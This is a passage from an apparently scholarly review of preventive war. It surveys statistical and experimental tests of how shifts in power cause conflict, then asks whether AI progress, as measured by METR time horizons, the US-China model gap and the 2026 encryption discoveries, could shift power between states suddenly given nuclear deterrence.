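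Krainin reports that Powell's own figures for the great powers are similarly small. The largest one-year shift between great powers from 1816 to 1990 was 6.8 per cent, and only 0.73 per cent of pairs not at war changed by more than 5 per cent in a year. Suppose the largest shift changed the chance of victory by 6.8 percentage points. It would then have ruled out every peaceful deal only if war destroyed less than about 6.4 per cent of what was at stake. Few great-power wars have destroyed so little, though leaders have sometimes expected them to.

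These figures make it hard to explain wars between great powers by a single year's economic growth. Krainin's model avoids this problem because small shifts can add up over decades. The index may also miss much larger sudden shifts. The loss of power that Japan feared in 1904, for example, was probably faster than any in Powell's figures.

### Expected shifts and the start of wars

Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, made the first general statistical test of the argument. He defined the preventive motive in measurable terms, counted how often it was present when states went to war, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. The motive was often present in both types of pair of states he examined, but it had no consistent effect on the probability of war.

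The first of these findings helps explain why historians find the motive so often. Relative power is nearly always changing, so in most pairs of states one side is losing ground. A historian who looks for a declining state before a war will usually find one, but the same is true before a year of peace. This is a good reason for caution about claims like Taylor's that every great-power war of a certain period began as a preventive war.

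The second finding is harder to interpret. "No consistent effect" means that the estimate changes with the states or years the researcher includes, not that the effect is zero. The theory predicts a higher risk of war only when a decline is large compared with the cost of fighting. A study that treats large and small declines alike can therefore miss the effect of the few dangerous ones among the many harmless ones.

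Leaders also act on what they expect, and their expectations do not appear in any index. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to solve this problem with a statistical model that forecasts each state's future power. They used it to estimate a state's future chance of winning a war against a given rival. The higher this estimate, the more likely the rival was to start a war against the state.

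This is the best support for the preventive argument among the general tests, because it also shows who attacked whom. Power transition theory usually predicts that the rising state will start the war. Bell and Johnson found more attacks on states that were expected to become stronger, as the preventive argument predicts. Using a forecast also reduces the problem of reverse causation, because a war changes the strength of the states that fight it. If a researcher used actual power in 1916 to represent what German leaders expected in 1914, the measure would partly reflect the effects of the war.

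This objection applies to the test in *Commitment Problems*, which compares the disputes that began in one year with the shift in power that actually happened by the next. Larger shifts did go with more disputes, and the association was too strong to attribute to chance, but the chapter calls the practical difference negligible. Part of this small association may come from disputes causing shifts in power, since states that have just begun a dispute often call up soldiers and buy weapons, which changes their power scores the next year.

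The formula could also make a real effect look smaller than it is. Suppose a tiny state's score rises from 0.02 to 0.03 per cent while a major power's stays at 10 per cent. The measured shift is 0.33, four times the average, but the tiny state is still helpless against the major power. Many politically relevant pairs consist of a tiny state and a major power, because a major power counts as relevant to every other state. The data therefore contain many apparently large shifts that could not have worried anybody.

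*Preventive war and sovereign debt* extended Lemke's study for pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992 and tested the theory that expensive borrowing makes it harder for a rising state to buy off its rival. It found evidence that war was more likely when interest on government debt was higher. High interest rates also make war more expensive to finance, which should discourage fighting, so the result would be unexpected without the theory. But lenders charge higher interest when they expect a war, so rates could rise before wars without helping to cause them. Wars between major powers are also so rare that one or two cases can change the estimate substantially.

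Country size also complicates the statistics. *Gravitating toward War* argues that large and powerful countries have more ability and more reason to get into conflicts, and that most statistical studies do not properly account for this. It finds that the size of two countries and the distance between them are more strongly related to conflict than any other factor such studies have identified. A country that grows quickly gains on its rivals, but it also becomes larger, with more interests abroad and more means of defending them. If it then fights more often, the reason may be its size rather than its rivals' fear of decline.

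### Overtaking and speed

Statistical studies of power transition theory say little about how fast power shifts, because they mainly test whether one state overtakes another. Slow growth can carry one state past another over fifty years, and a sudden jump can still leave a state far behind its rival. Organski and Kugler found in *The War Ledger* that the leading powers had fought each other only when one was overtaking the other, although about half of the overtakings they counted passed peacefully. Woosang Kim later added alliances, and Kim and Morrow concluded from their own statistics that any measure of a state's strength has to include the support of its allies. Declining states often look for allies, so once allies are counted, the overtaking may come some time after the rising state has passed its rival on its own. Kim and Morrow also doubted that overtakings cause great wars directly,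 because no government starts a war that it expects to be long and bloody. They thought an overtaking may cause a small war, which grows if other powers have reasons to join. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) cites Organski's observation that the weaker side started nearly all the major wars of recent history. This seems to count against the preventive argument, in which the declining state is usually the stronger one, although a weaker state can also expect to decline, as Japan did in 1904.

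### What the index misses

Levy accepts that the Correlates of War index captures gradual change well, but it would not properly capture any of the four sudden shifts on his list. Building a railway might raise a state's score slightly because the work uses steel, but the index would not register the railway's opening, when most of the military effect arrives.

The other components have the same weakness. Army reforms can make the same number of soldiers mobilise faster or fight better. A bomb programme adds to military spending and energy use for several years, but this counts like any other spending in the index, and the first weapon does not raise the index at all. Levy notes that arms sales are easier to measure because researchers can count tanks and aircraft, but they have to add these counts themselves.

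He also objects to combining everything in one number, and says studies like Lemke's could use several indicators instead. Separate figures for military, economic and demographic strength would at least show which kind of growth alarms rivals, though they would still miss a half-finished railway.

Suppose a study covers 10,000 observations, 20 of which contain sudden shifts, and two of those shifts lead to war. The other 9,980 observations contain eight wars. War would then be about 125 times as likely when there is a sudden shift as when there isn't. But if the index misses all 20 shifts, the two wars will look as if they began without a shift in power, and the study will find no effect. Lemke's result is therefore weak evidence that sudden shifts are safe.

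Bell and Johnson's finding supports the general claim that states attack rivals they expect to grow stronger, but it does not show that the same growth would be more dangerous if it came all at once. A statistical forecast extrapolates from what researchers have already measured, so Japan could not have used one to predict when the railway around Lake Baikal would open. To test the effect of speed, researchers would have to compare fast and slow shifts of similar size, and annual totals contain hardly any fast ones.

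The index may also be a poor measure of military strength in general. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the usual ratio of two states' scores predicted who would prevail in a militarised dispute barely better than guessing. A new measure they built from the same data using machine learning predicted the outcomes about ten times as well. It also usually improved the fit of the statistical models when they used it in 18 earlier studies that had controlled for relative power.

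Carroll and Kenkel's measure is closer to relative power as bargaining models define it, which is the chance of winning. If the older ratio is mostly noise as a guide to that chance, its year-to-year changes are probably noisier still, and studies that rely on them will tend to underestimate the effect of real shifts. The new measure should therefore give a fairer test of gradual shifts. But it is built from the same totals of people, steel and soldiers, so it omits anything those totals leave out, such as a railway or a new weapon.

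### Counts of nuclear programmes

A researcher can avoid much of this difficulty by studying a kind of sudden shift that other records document. Nuclear programmes are the best available example, because historians know roughly when most of them began and when they produced a weapon.

Sobek, Foster and Robison compared countries with and without nuclear weapons programmes to see how often others started militarised conflicts against them. The risk of attack rose as a country came closer to having a bomb, especially over disputed territory. Once it had one, the risk fell sharply, although not below the level for countries that had never tried to get one. They attribute this pattern to rivals trying to settle old disputes while they still have the advantage.

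The pattern fits the preventive argument, but countries also seek nuclear weapons because they are in danger. If relations with a neighbour are getting worse, a government may speed up its programme, and the neighbour may attack for reasons unrelated to the bomb. Nuclear states remained at least as likely to be attacked as countries without programmes, which suggests that many of them were in dangerous regions. Being in a dangerous region would not by itself explain why the risk increases as the weapon gets nearer, unless their disputes were becoming more serious at the same time. The study also includes all kinds of militarised conflict, so a border clash counts as much as a raid on a reactor.

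Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, asked instead which expected shifts are the most dangerous. In Fearon's model, the size of shift needed to cause war does not depend on how strong the two states are to begin with. Schub thought this unrealistic for two reasons. A state loses less by fighting a weak opponent than a strong one, so a smaller shift should be enough to make war worthwhile. Governments that dislike risk should also be more willing to fight when they are nearly sure to win, because a 90 per cent chance of victory leaves much less uncertainty than an even chance.

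Both arguments imply that the danger is greatest when a very strong state faces a weak one that is about to become stronger. On a poster about the same project, Schub reported a test on 113 observations of rivals with nuclear programmes and 16 of shifts in capability between major powers. He compared the states' military spending before the shift and controlled for factors including whether they shared a border, their forms of government and how long the shift would take.

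Schub illustrated the size of the effect by comparing a fairly equal pair of states, Egypt and Iraq between 1976 and 2002, with a very unequal one, the United States and Iraq between 1987 and 2000. Moving from the first pair to the second raised the estimated probability of a preventive conflict from 16 to 37 per cent. These percentages are much higher than the risk of war in most studies because every observation already involves an expected shift in power.

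This result contradicts Levy's expectation that complete power transitions would be the more dangerous kind of shift and that an enormous advantage would make a state less anxious to act. Schub concludes that transitions between near-equals are not especially dangerous, and on the poster he calls this good news for the United States and China. The attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran fit his account well, since each target had far weaker conventional forces than its attacker.

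Schub's test cannot show that expected shifts cause war, because it leaves out pairs of states in which nobody expected one. He also warns that such shifts do not happen at random. If a powerful rival's threats deter most weak states from starting a programme, as Debs and Monteiro argue, the ones that go ahead may be unusually hostile or unusually bad at judging the danger. And since the United States is the stronger side in many of the most unequal pairs, part of the effect could reflect American policy rather than inequality itself. General studies of conflict seem to find the opposite pattern. *Gravitating toward War* reports that, by measures of relative capability, unequal pairs seem to fight less. Both findings can be true if a weak state normally gives in to a strong one and becomes a target only when it is about to gain the means to refuse.

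*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack or consider it if the two countries had a history of violent conflict, if the target was highly autocratic, and if their interests diverged. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that every state that suffered such an attack was undemocratic, although several democracies built or considered building a bomb.

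The link with violent conflict is clear, but its strength is uncertain. The coefficient is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so values between about 0.9 and 4.8 are reasonably compatible with the data. Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same numbers. This rules out a mistake in the calculation but does not test whether the cases were well chosen.

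The choice of cases matters because many of the attacks took place during wars that had already begun. British commandos tried to destroy a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942. Iranian jets lightly damaged Iraq's reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq had invaded Iran, and from 1984 Iraq repeatedly bombed the power station Iran was building at Bushehr. A state at war with another will naturally have a violent history with it, and may bomb its nuclear plants along with its refineries. Fuhrmann counts only a handful of raids outside existing wars before 2012 or so, which is too few to draw many statistical conclusions from.

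In a 2009 version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred states from attacking. That is hard to reconcile with the American decisions on the Soviet Union and North Korea. Part of the explanation may be that they also studied attacks that governments seriously considered and then abandoned. In the 1980s, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute, partly because officials feared international condemnation. Fear of retaliation or condemnation may stop a government from carrying out an attack even if it does little to stop the planning. In a later overview, Fuhrmann accepts that the expectation of serious consequences helped to restrain the United States from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities.

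Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* uses a newer dataset of preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023 and finds that such attacks have become more common. This does not necessarily mean that a given programme is more likely to be attacked, since that also depends on how many programmes existed. The data end before the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026, which continue the trend.

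## Laboratory and survey experiments

In an experiment, researchers can separate the fear of a rival's rise from other reasons for fighting because they randomly assign who faces a shift in power, or who can make a binding promise about it. They cannot fully separate these motives using counts of wars.

### A game with and without binding promises

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, asked volunteers to play national leaders bargaining over a prize of 10 points. In the first stage, countries A and B are equally strong. If they fight, each seizes half the prize and loses 2 points to the war, leaving each with 3. In the second stage, A is stronger and would seize 70 per cent, so a war would leave A with 5 points and B with 1. A first proposes a division, and B either accepts it for the time being or goes to war. If B accepts, A confirms its demand in the second stage, and B again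 accepts or fights.

In some games the computer held A to its first demand, and in others A could change the demand after becoming stronger, which created a commitment problem. If the demand is binding, A should ask for 7 points, and B should accept the remaining 3, which is as much as B could get by fighting. If A can change its demand, it should later ask for 9, and B should foresee this and fight in the first stage. The shift in power was the same in both conditions, so only whether the demand was binding could explain a difference between them.

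About 70 people took part, changing opponents after every round. According to the instructions reprinted in the supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War*, the computer chose nine rounds at random and paid 50 cents for each point. The prize in a round was therefore worth $5 at most, and a war destroyed $2 of it.

After five rounds, the groups that had started with binding promises lost them, and the other groups gained them. Among players who knew each other's costs of war, the share of games that ended in war rose from 33 to 67 per cent when promises stopped being binding and fell from 56 to 11 per cent when they became binding. Among players who did not know their opponent's costs, the share rose from 11 to 67 per cent and fell from 71 to 43 per cent. Each figure rests on only about nine pairs of players, but all four changes were in the direction the theory predicts.

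In the next five rounds, B could attack at any time, even before hearing A's demand. Quek's estimates imply that B chose war in about 73 per cent of these games when A could change its demand and in 8 per cent when it could not.

Hiding the opponent's cost of war did not significantly change how often players fought. This fits Powell's view that scholars had given uncertainty too large a role, but the test was narrow. Players were unsure only of that cost, which could be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points. They knew exactly how strong the opponent was and would become, which governments rarely know.

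Some players fought even though A's promise was binding. In each of the first three rounds, at least two-thirds of these wars followed an offer of exactly 3 points, the same amount B could get by fighting. The theory assumes that B accepts when the two are equal, but a person may prefer to punish a greedy opponent if they can do so without losing any points. Other players kept the peace when the theory predicted war, perhaps because they expected A to be fair.

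They could reasonably have hoped so, because the shift in this game does not meet Powell's condition. B can get 3 points by fighting now and A can get 5 by fighting later, which add up to less than the prize of 10. In the second stage, A can leave B with 4 points and still do better than by fighting. The game therefore tests Fearon's version of the argument, in which war depends on the rising state taking everything it can.

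### When the players expect a longer future

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested a shift large enough to rule out every peaceful deal. Pairs of students divided a resource worth 1 point in each period. If the declining player rejected an offer, a lottery decided who would own the whole resource from then on, and each player lost 0.2 points. The rising player's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 in every later period.

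After each period, the game continued with a probability of 0.3 in some sessions and 0.7 in others. This probability served as the discount factor, since a period that may never come is worth less today. At 0.3, the declining player should accept any first offer of at least 0.73. At 0.7, the later periods matter so much that the declining player should always fight, even if offered the whole resource in the first period.

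The 72 students each played everyone else in their session, then repeated the whole set of games. They received $1 per point in one of the two repetitions, plus $10 for coming. In the first repetition, the declining players rejected 55 per cent of first offers when the future was likely to be short and 54 per cent when it was likely to be long. In the second, the rates were 51 and 63 per cent. The difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test), but it was much clearer for generous offers. Players rejected 35 per cent of offers of at least 0.7 when they expected a short future and 61 per cent when they expected a long one.

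This is the opposite of what scholars usually expect, which is that repeated dealings encourage cooperation. It also supports Levy's suggestion that elected leaders' shorter time horizons make them less inclined to preventive war.

The theory did much worse at predicting how often people would fight. It predicted that players would never fight when the future was likely to be short, but they did so about half the time. Much of this fighting happened because the rising players offered too little. Their average offer was 0.63, while their opponents should have demanded 0.73. When the future was likely to be long, the declining players should have rejected every offer, but they accepted more than a third.

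Tingley thinks people come closer to the theory as they learn the game. He also had undergraduates play the long-future version, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a first offer, but the margin of error ran from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely.

### Japan after the oil embargo

Quek studied the records of conferences between Japan's top leaders from July to December 1941 to find out whether governments reason like the players in his game. On 1 August, the United States began a total oil embargo in response to Japan's occupation of southern Indochina. Japan could not fight for long without imported oil.

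At the conference of 2 July, Japanese leaders mostly discussed the war in China and a possible war with the Soviet Union. They accepted some risk of war with Britain and the United States, but heard no specific plan to attack the Americans. On 6 September, by contrast, the navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, warned that oil and other supplies were "dwindling day by day". Suzuki Teiichi, director of the planning board, expected Japan's liquid fuel to run out by the following June or July.

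Briefing papers for the September meeting described the commitment problem almost exactly as Fearon later would. The papers said that if Japan gave way for the sake of a temporary peace, the United States would grow stronger and was "sure to demand more and more concessions on our part". In November, Prime Minister Tojo Hideki said he feared that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it "just sat tight".

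These records are better evidence than most of what survives from 1914, because officials made them at the time and the argument became prominent only after the embargo. But they record leaders trying to persuade one another, and some of the men who used the oil shortage to argue for war may have wanted to conquer South-East Asia anyway. Quek also chose the case because the shift was sharp and the records were good, and he does not claim to explain the whole war. The American naval build-up, which also frightened Japan, was a more gradual shift that had begun before the embargo.

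The embargo also differed from the shifts in the models because the United States had caused Japan's decline on purpose and could have stopped it by selling oil again. The two governments could therefore have bargained over the source of the shift, as Chadefaux expects. But the United States wanted Japan to give up much of what it had conquered, and even if Japan had agreed, it would still have depended on a supplier that could cut it off again.

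### Speed and the time left to negotiate

Japan's leaders also worried about how fast they were losing strength. In September 1941 they decided to complete preparations for war by late October, and in November they set a final deadline of early December. The foreign minister, Togo Shigenori, told the November conference that the lack of time left little room for diplomacy. Fear of decline had led Japan to set a deadline that made a settlement harder to reach. In the basic models, bargaining takes no time, so they don't capture this effect.

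The records cannot show whether more time would have led to an agreement, so Quek tested this in his laboratory. He kept the size of the shift the same, but it now happened after 30 seconds in some games and after 60 in others. The players could finish both stages of bargaining before the shift, and in theory they always should have, because A knew that B would fight rather than wait to become weaker.

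When the shift came after 60 seconds, 56 per cent of the pairs fought, and when it came after 30 seconds, 88 per cent did. With 35 pairs, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. But participants in one session played the game three times, and the result depends on which of their rounds the analysis includes. With the second round, the printed rates are 76 per cent at 60 seconds and 67 per cent at 30 seconds. With the third, they are 82 and 61 per cent. Quek describes these figures as consistent with his first result, although as printed they show more fighting when the shift came later, and neither difference is statistically significant. He considers the test preliminary.

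Even the first result concerns only one way speed might matter, because the shift was instantaneous in both versions and only the warning before it varied. The result bears on Levy's argument that a fast rise leaves less time to find alternatives to war, but it does not test whether a jump is more dangerous than a series of small steps that begins at the same moment. The players had also just played several rounds in which attacking early was often the best choice, so some may have attacked out of habit.

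### How the public sees a rising power

People may reason differently about a real country than about points in a game. In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley gave 1,372 Americans a scenario in which the United States and another country shared an island. The other country was going to become either slightly or much more powerful, and it now proposed to take over a small part of the American territory. Respondents had to accept or reject the proposal. Some also read that both countries would publicly commit to the new division.

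Without a public commitment, respondents were significantly more likely to reject the proposal if the other country was about to become much more powerful. The commitment removed this effect, although in Fearon's theory it should have made no difference. Another experiment, *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, similarly found that people often avoid conflict by sticking to the outcome of a procedure for settling disputes, even when no contract binds them.

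Japan's leaders in 1941 were far less trusting than the survey's respondents. At the July conference, one of them justified a possible attack on the Soviet Union, with which Japan had a neutrality pact, by citing Soviet "habitual acts of betrayal". The survey gave respondents no history of broken promises, which may be why a public commitment reassured them so easily.

Tingley also asked respondents to explain their answers, and used software to group the explanations by the words they had in common. The most common theme was that the United States should use its advantage while it still had one. Others wrote that the rival would exploit its strength later, or that giving way would look weak. Many wrote about the deaths and expense a war would bring, or about ways to avoid using force, without reasoning about the future balance of power.

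Another 1,388 people read a version in which the United States had become stronger since the two countries divided the territory. Their support for demanding more land was weaker than the first group's support for resisting a loss of land. This limited support depended on telling them that many Americans disliked the existing division. When Tingley left that out in a separate experiment, nobody favoured an aggressive policy. Some respondents wrote that being stronger did not entitle their country to the land, or that it should keep its agreements.

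If people in a rising state feel this way, its government may demand less than the models assume. That would make the commitment problem milder, but only if the declining state knew about this restraint. The same survey suggests that people expect other countries to abuse new power in ways they would not want their own country to. A declining state could therefore launch a preventive attack to avoid demands that the rising state's public would not have supported.

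### From volunteers to governments

Quek argues that the small stakes he used probably make the effect look weaker than it is. A player who trusts the wrong person loses about a dollar, whereas a government may lose many lives, so it should be less trusting. This is plausible, but higher stakes also make war more frightening. A volunteer risks very little by clicking a button marked "war", while fear of retaliation seems to have stopped several governments from attacking nuclear programmes.

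Officials may also think differently from students. A 2006 study by Mintz and colleagues, which Tingley cites, found that students and military officers looked for different information when making decisions about a conflict. Tingley expects leaders with experience of shifting power to behave more as the theory predicts, and sees no reason why a longer future would affect them in the opposite way. If he is right, officials would fight less often than students when a peaceful deal is possible, and more often when it is not.

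The fixed rules are a greater obstacle. The players knew how large the shift would be and when it would come, and they could not prevent it. They had no allies, could not buy weapons and could not offer to disarm. These rules let researchers isolate the commitment problem, but they also remove most of what governments do instead of fighting. The declining player could only accept an offer or go to war, whereas in 1994 the United States could negotiate a freeze on the North Korean nuclear programme itself.

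## Whether AI progress shifts power between states suddenly

The players in Quek's and Tingley's games knew how far power would shift and when, but no government has such numbers for artificial intelligence (AI). The best AI systems are improving very quickly, and the United States and China lead in building them. It is much less clear how much a better system adds to either country's chance of winning a war.

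### From a better model to a stronger state

A new AI model, the trained program at the core of an AI system, can change relative power only through several steps. It has to do something that earlier models could not. A company, ministry or army then has to use it, and that use has to lead to better weapons, better intelligence or a larger economy. Finally, these gains have to improve the state's odds against a particular rival.

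A company can release an AI model in a day, but putting it to use takes longer. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon imagines an AI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. An army would still need factories to build the drones, and people with conflicting interests would have to settle thousands of details before the army could use them in combat. In another chapter, Karl Mueller assumes that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to widely adopt artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at a broad range of important tasks.

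This delay can turn a jump in capability into a gradual shift in power. Suppose a new model would eventually raise a state's chance of winning from 0.40 to 0.70, as in the earlier worked example, but the state's armed forces need six years to make full use of it. If they adopt it at an even pace, the chance of winning rises by 0.05 a year. That slower rise leads to war only if governments are far more patient than they would need to be for a one-year jump to cause war.

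The country with the best model may not make the best use of it. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first because they expect to obtain the technology through espionage and use it better. They might also doubt that the American government could control what a private laboratory had built.

Cyber operations are the main exception to slow adoption. A program that finds flaws in a rival's networks doesn't require a factory, so an intelligence agency might use it within weeks. Steady progress can also shift power suddenly if it crosses a threshold. Russia, for example, laid railway track for years but gained most of the military benefit at the end. For AI, the most important threshold would be the ability to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

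### The pace of progress

The nonprofit METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

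At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. This is very fast, but it is a steady trend rather than a jump, and it is weak evidence of a shift in relative power if rivals are improving at the same rate. When the leader's models can do 27-hour tasks, a rival that follows the same trend three months behind can do 15-hour tasks. A year later, both figures will be ten times as large, so the ratio between them will be the same.

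The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in the horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

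AI is progressing faster at some kinds of work than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can use the results for training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Much military planning is probably more like these tasks than like programming, because nobody can check a war plan before the war.

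Models also seem to achieve less in everyday work than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's tests with OpenAI's and Google's figures for AI performance inside the two companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the test-based estimates of task length were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Few organisations know the models better than these companies, so a defence ministry is unlikely to use them more effectively at first.

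A leader could widen its lead if its AI did much of the research on the next AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes METR's October 2026 study of this at Anthropic, a leading American AI company. METR's best estimate was that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If a company three months ahead progressed at twice its rival's speed, it would be fifteen months ahead after a year, measured at the rival's pace. But rivals also use AI in their research, so the lead would grow this fast only if the leader's models were far more useful for research than theirs.

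### The leader's margin

The most recent estimates of the leader's margin compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

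These figures do not measure the gap between the United States and China. Ergo's lag shows that open-weight models trail closed ones within the United States too. Chinese companies may have closed models that are better than Kimi, which would make the national gap smaller than 93 days. American companies also have unreleased models, which would make the gap larger.

More direct estimates give a similar range but also rely on open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a Mozilla estimate of the lag behind the American frontier. She Zongming (2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that the earlier Kimi K3 model had reduced the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from more than a year to about four months.

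The gap between American and Chinese models can look very different from one month to the next because companies release models at different times. In July 2026 analysts said Kimi K3 could narrow China's gap with the United States within "weeks", according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Over the next two months Chinese companies released little that attracted attention while American companies released several leading models, and Shen describes growing doubts about whether China could keep up. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) puts that model's score in late October at 55 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points below the leader. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts it 11 to 12 points behind by early December, although the index may have changed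 in between.

A government that judged the balance in October could therefore have reached a very different conclusion from one that judged it in September or December. The underlying lag of three or four months is also short compared with the years it takes to field a new weapon. If a rival can build an equally good model before the leader's armed forces have adopted theirs, a lead in AI may never become a lead in military power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites some writers who argue that espionage could also make any advantage short-lived.

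### What rivals can see

Satellites can photograph data centres, and governments can track many exports of advanced chips. But computing capacity only partly indicates what a company's models can do, because a better algorithm can produce a stronger model on the same chips.

An algorithm is much easier to hide than a railway or a reactor. Even outsiders invited by a company to examine its work may be unable to share what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had considered most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers. A rival government could therefore miss a real jump in capability, or fear one that is not happening.

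Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is also harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments may disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Each might then expect to win a war, which would be dangerous even without a shift in power.

### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The discovery is of obvious interest to states. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. The companies reported them to the American government and are keeping their methods secret.

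A government that could exploit such weaknesses before anyone else knew of them might read a rival's messages, including old ones it had recorded but could not decipher. So far the main effect has been to speed up the replacement of vulnerable encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, called for faster upgrades, and that eight large technology companies supported the call. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace their own encryption by the middle of 2027, instead of several years from now.

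The discoveries do not affect the American government's "post-quantum" encryption standards, which use different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and did not name the vulnerable algorithms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that one NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. But in a statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

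The United States would struggle to turn this discovery into a lasting advantage. American banks, companies and agencies need secure encryption too, and a public warning to them also prompts rivals to upgrade. If the government had kept quiet to spy on others, it would have left its own country exposed. Foreign laboratories might also find the same weaknesses soon. Anthropic acknowledges in its statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. If foreign laboratories lag by three or four months, they could catch up before everyone has upgraded.

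### Why nuclear weapons may limit what AI can change

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the research organisation RAND take the possibility of a sudden shift more seriously. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), they warn that the first country with AGI might suddenly acquire decisive "wonder weapons", such as a cyberattack that left its victim unable to respond in kind. AGI could also change the global balance of power more broadly, they warn, though they think adopting a technology well usually matters more than inventing it first. They also worry that AGI could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, become a threat in its own right, and make relations between states less stable.

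Fearon considers the first two dangers too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or an attack. He argues that nuclear weapons made it possible for a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. No state can reliably protect its cities from an enemy with a secure second strike, meaning that enough of the enemy's nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to answer in kind.

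Once a country has nuclear weapons, the size of its army and economy matters much less to its survival. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of America's, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, it would have needed a powerful ally to protect it from a determined great power. Fearon argues that its weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, and that the United States has not been able to make it disarm despite having thousands more warheads.

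He compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength could decide the outcome. He likens a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as the balance of conventional forces.

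In Powell's terms, nuclear weapons reduce the shift in power that AI can cause and make war more destructive. AI might make one state far richer and its conventional forces far better, but a nuclear-armed rival could still destroy its cities. AI could make conquering that rival worthwhile only if it let the attacker destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons or build a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon expects AI to make neither possible, so he sees no "discontinuous leap in classical military advantage" from getting to AGI first that would justify panic.

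He applies this conclusion to all AI, from present systems to superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities but still have to obey the laws of physics. A superintelligence could not predict a general's private coin toss, or forecast a complicated war's outcome without information that nobody has.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

AI might help a state find its rival's submarines and mobile launchers by combining data from many sensors. Fearon replies that a disarming strike would still depend on thousands of uncertain steps, carried out almost simultaneously and without any realistic test, so the attacker could not reliably estimate its chance of success. He also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data may be too hard for any computer, and that the defender can make it harder by adding decoys.

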